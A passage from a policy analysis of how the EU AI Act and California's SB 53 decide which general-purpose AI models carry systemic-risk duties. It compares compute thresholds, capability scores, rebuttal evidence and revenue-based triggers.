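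Article 52(4) would still let the Commission designate that model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII (European Commission, *Article 52*). These include evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons.

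The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, did not change the first two powers. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them.

### What the Commission accepts as rebuttal evidence

A provider has to estimate its model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52(2), it may argue in the same notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk.

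Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider can do this by showing that the model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities. The evidence should include benchmark results, which may be forecasts if the model does not exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, and the tools and context length they expect it to have.

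The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. If a provider trains a model to refuse questions about pathogens, for example, the Commission can count this towards the provider's duty to reduce risk, but the model keeps its classification.

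Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the extra duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider that waited for the decision before complying would already be in breach. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

Comparing a planned model with the most advanced model at the time of notification disadvantages providers that notify early. The best model in September 2026 had an ECI of 166, and the leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose a provider gave notice then of a model it expected to reach 166 on release a year later. The forecast would match the most advanced model at notification, but if the trend continued, the leading score at release would be about 180 and the new model would be a year behind.

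### The unfinished revision of the 10^25 threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, in July 2025, France and Germany were pushing the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52(2) already provided one. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

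An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi described the threshold as a test of whether the EU could keep its rules both current and predictable for companies.

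Article 51(2) still set the threshold at 10^25 on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold or confirmed a designation since then. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with the technology, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission was then reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to questions about their safety and security measures. Such questions could also help it find capable models below the threshold.

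People who call the 10^25 threshold outdated may mean that it is too low or too high, depending on what they think the law should cover. It is too low if the law should cover only the most advanced models. Raising it to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. But the threshold is too high if the law should keep covering a fixed level of capability, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level.

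The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. The risk of misuse supports lowering it, because a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. A capability index cannot settle this disagreement, but it would let the Commission state which level of capability it wants to cover.

### Five possible designs

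A regulator could give a capability measure the main role in the law or a supporting one. It could also look at the company that makes the model instead of the model's capability. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Known before training | Who measures | How often the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability score replaces compute | A forecast of the score | Developers of all general-purpose models | About every six months |
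| Compute selects models for testing, and the score decides | Whether the model needs testing | Developers above the compute line | Every six months for the tests, less often for compute |
| Compute creates a presumption, and capability evidence can overturn it | Whether the presumption applies | Providers that object, and the regulator when it designates | Rarely, but with more disputes as the line ages |
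| A capability index resets the compute line | Whether the model is above the current line | The regulator | Perhaps once a year |
| Revenue, users or research spending decides | Revenue and spending, but not users | Companies, from their own records | Occasionally, as prices and the industry grow |

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend the six-month interval for their benchmark formula. A compression score would need new text for every round of testing, but its unit would stay the same.

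### A capability score in place of compute

If a score alone decided which models the law covered, the regulator would no longer have to decide how to count the compute used for distillation, reasoning training or synthetic data. The law could also cover capable models below the compute threshold, such as Qwen2.5-72B.

But every model would then need to be tested. Transformer argues that this would be a "death knell for many startups", because they would have to run slow, expensive evaluations of dangerous capabilities on models that obviously lack them. It says that only the largest companies could afford such a system, and that thousands of evaluations would be wasted.

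The cost of testing depends on the test. At the limits Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for each benchmark, running four benchmarks would require up to $4,000 and 12 days of one person's work. The Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP of training, which costs about $70,000 in computing at the 2024 price Heim and Koessler assumed. The tests would add up to about 6% to that bill, plus wages, which might exceed the $4,000. This would burden a small company but probably not put it out of business.

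Tiers further reduce the cost of testing. Running all four benchmarks on all 33 models in the EU trial would take 132 tests. The proposed tiers would cut this to 72, with all 33 models tested on the first benchmark, 14 on each of the next two and 11 on the last. A developer whose model scores below the minimum on the first benchmark would pay for only that test. The saving would be larger across the whole market, where a larger share of models are weak, and larger still if the last tier included expensive tests of agents.

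Transformer's objection is much stronger against a law that required tests for biological or cyber capabilities at the first step. Those tests can need specialists and weeks of work. A general score could be an easier way to decide which models take them, but it might miss a specialised model with one dangerous skill.

A law based only on capability scores would also create a problem for companies that modify existing models. Suppose a start-up spends $5,000 adapting a leading open model to answer legal questions. The adapted model would still get a high general score, so the start-up would have the same duties as the company that built the original. Under the Commission's guidelines, responsibility depends partly on how much compute the modification used. A law that didn't count compute would need another way to separate small changes from large ones.

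The Commission may also lack the power to adopt this design by itself. Article 51(3) lets it amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks, but does not clearly let it remove compute from the test.

### Forecasting the score before training

A capability score comes too late for duties that should start before training, such as protecting the model from theft. A law could instead require developers to forecast the score, which the Commission already allows them to do when they contest a classification.

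Forecasts work best when a developer repeats a familiar method at a larger scale. Ruan and colleagues found a close link between training compute and general capability within families of similarly trained models. Their successful predictions of performance on other tasks are less useful here because most used the benchmark scores of existing models.

A change in training method can make a forecast badly wrong. For example, a forecast of o1's capability based only on the pre-training of GPT-4o, its probable base model, would have missed the gains from reasoning training. Individual skills are also harder to forecast than averages, as the results of Lourie and colleagues show.

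A law would therefore need to allow for forecast error. Suppose the legal threshold is an ECI of 150, and forecasts are typically off by 3 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a model with a forecast of 148 has about a 25% chance of reaching 150. If lawmakers wanted early notification whenever that chance was 10% or more, they would have to require it for forecasts of about 146 or higher.

The regulator could then ask for tests at set points during training, for example after a quarter, half and three quarters of the planned compute. Each test would replace part of the forecast with a measurement. But scores from an unfinished base model would not include the effect of post-training.

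Developers who wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to forecast low. The regulator could check each forecast against the final score and keep a record. If a company's last four models had each scored about 5 points above its forecasts, the regulator could add 5 points to its next forecast. This would not work for a new company, or for one that also lowered its final scores.

### Compute as a filter and capability as the test

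In a two-stage system, a model above a compute threshold must be tested, but the full duties apply only if it scores high. Transformer supports a version in which the second stage tests for dangerous capabilities and only those results can lead to restrictions.

Crossing the compute line would then place little burden on a developer, so lawmakers could set it lower than a line that triggers all the duties at once. This matters for models trained with unusually efficient methods. With the line at 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B would take the test and fall short of GPT-4o, narrowly or clearly depending on whose results the regulator used. Qwen2.5-72B would not take the test at all, so the law would cover neither model. With the line at 5 × 10^24, both would take the test, and the law would cover Qwen on the trial's results.

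The regulator would have to lower the filter over time as methods improved. The filter might still miss distilled models, so the regulator could require a test for any student model whose teacher was above the line, unless the student was too small to matter.

The European Commission already uses a similar approach to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Under its guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, and a model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it may consider benchmarks for this purpose in future.

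A two-stage law also needs rules for the period between crossing the compute line and getting a test result. If no duties applied before the result, a developer could train a very capable model for months without adequate security. Lawmakers could apply the security and notification duties as soon as training began and leave the more expensive ones until after the test, though a developer whose model turned out to be weak would then have paid for some security it did not need.

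### Compute as a presumption and capability as evidence

The EU's present system gives capability evidence a smaller role. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the full duties unless its provider wins an exemption, and a model below that threshold avoids them in practice unless the Commission designates it. Meta could use benchmark results to contest the classification of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and the Commission could use them to designate one like Qwen2.5-72B.

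This avoids testing every model for legal purposes. It also lets the Commission weigh several kinds of evidence, which would help with a result like METR's three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The provider pays to build its case for an exemption, and the Commission has to find the capable models below the threshold.

The system works well only while exemptions are rare. Article 52(2) describes them as exceptional, but a model has high-impact capabilities only if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 117 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027. Most of these will be well behind the leaders, so most of their providers could claim an exemption. The Commission would have to decide each case separately, give reasons, and hear the provider before rejecting a claim. Leaving the threshold unchanged would therefore create more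 work for the Commission.

The evidence in these cases comes from a company that benefits from low scores. Because the company bears the burden of proof, the Commission can reject a low score that the company has not explained. It could also ask for the best result from any reasonable test set-up and compare it with the company's advertising.

An exemption can end if the model improves. The European Commission requires the provider to notify it again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially, and it treats a model as the same model if the same provider trains it further. If a company won an exemption for a base model and then added reasoning training, it would have to report any large gain in capability, and the Commission could then withdraw the exemption.

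### A compute line that follows a capability index

A regulator could keep compute as the legal trigger and use a capability index to update the threshold. Each year, it would fit a line to the scores and training compute of recent models, choose the capability level it wanted to cover, and find how much compute an average model needed to reach it.

Suppose an average model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 140 on an index, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. To cover models that score at least 150, the regulator sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A year later, better methods have raised scores by 5 points at every level of compute, while the leading models have gained 14 points. The new compute threshold depends on whether the regulator keeps the target score at 150 or raises it as the leading models improve.

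| | Target score | Average score at 10^25 FLOP | Compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 150 | 140 | 10^26 |
| Second year, same target | 150 | 145 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Second year, target rises with the leading models | 164 | 145 | 7.9 × 10^26 |

With the same data, the threshold falls by about two thirds in one case and rises almost eightfold in the other. The regulator would have to choose the target openly, whereas anyone proposing a new compute threshold today can leave the target unstated.

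Developers could check before training whether they were above the current line. They would gain little from lowering their scores, because one model has little effect on a line fitted to many. The regulator would pay for the index, though it could use published scores and the ECI's public code.

Individual models would still score above or below the line, so half of those trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute would reach the target. The regulator could miss fewer capable models by lowering the threshold tenfold. If scores typically vary by 5 points around the line, only about 2% of models trained with that smaller amount would reach the target, but the law would then cover many more models that score below it.

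The method also needs reliable compute figures. Epoch AI infers some of its figures from benchmark scores, so using them to relate compute to benchmark scores would be circular. The Commission gets better figures through notifications, which must give the compute to two significant digits. But notifications cover only models above the current threshold, and a regulator deciding whether to lower the threshold most needs data from below it.

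Article 51(3) suits this design because it mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold. The European Commission has said it could change the value or introduce additional thresholds. A new value each year would still make planning harder, and the European Parliament and the Council can block the delegated act that sets it. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by announcing each value a year ahead and applying it only to training runs that start afterwards.

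### Revenue, users and research spending

Some triggers use neither compute nor capability. The number of users indicates how widely a model's failures could spread, which is why the EU's rules for online platforms use it. Recital 111 of the AI Act also allows thresholds for AI models to consider the number of users. As adopted in 2024, Annex XIII of the Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

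Transformer objects that the number of users, the money spent on a model and its "demonstrated impact" all track performance less closely than compute does, and that many such measures are available only after release. The number of users can be misleading because a highly capable model used only in-house has no outside users, while a weak chatbot in a popular phone app may have millions.

The timing objection does not apply to revenue or research spending, because a company knows last year's figures before it starts training. Accountants can also check these figures without access to the model. Revenue alone is a poor guide to capability, since a supermarket chain may earn far more than an AI laboratory. The three American state laws therefore combine it with compute to decide which frontier developers get the heavier duties.

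Spending on AI research is closer to what lawmakers care about. It would include the experiments behind a better training method, which final-run compute leaves out, and the cost of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. It would also cover a company that used its best model only in-house. But a company can spend heavily and still produce a weak model, and a small team can copy published methods cheaply. Companies could also dispute which salaries and chips count as AI research.

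Because these triggers apply to a company, they suit company-wide duties, such as securing its computers, protecting whistleblowers and reporting how it uses models internally. They don't show which of its models need a safety test. Requiring safety tests for every model would burden a large company that releases dozens of small ones, so the law would still need a compute or capability threshold for individual models.

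Whichever trigger a law uses, it must also say who pays for any official testing. The European Union has already made providers pay for certain tests of high-risk AI systems that the Commission arranges before the systems go on sale. A similar fee for general-purpose models could rise with revenue, so that a start-up would pay less than OpenAI.

### California's yearly review

California reconsiders SB 53's definitions on a fixed schedule, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. A compute threshold updated with a capability index would fit the law's preference for early, simple and verifiable definitions better than a pure capability score, and would help keep the definition close to the frontier. The department could also recommend testing models just below the threshold to find out how many capable ones the law misses.

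In California, the department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass any new number or test. The state's definitions would then no longer match those of New York and Illinois unless those states changed theirs too. By contrast, the Commission can change the EU threshold itself by delegated act, but it has no deadline for deciding.
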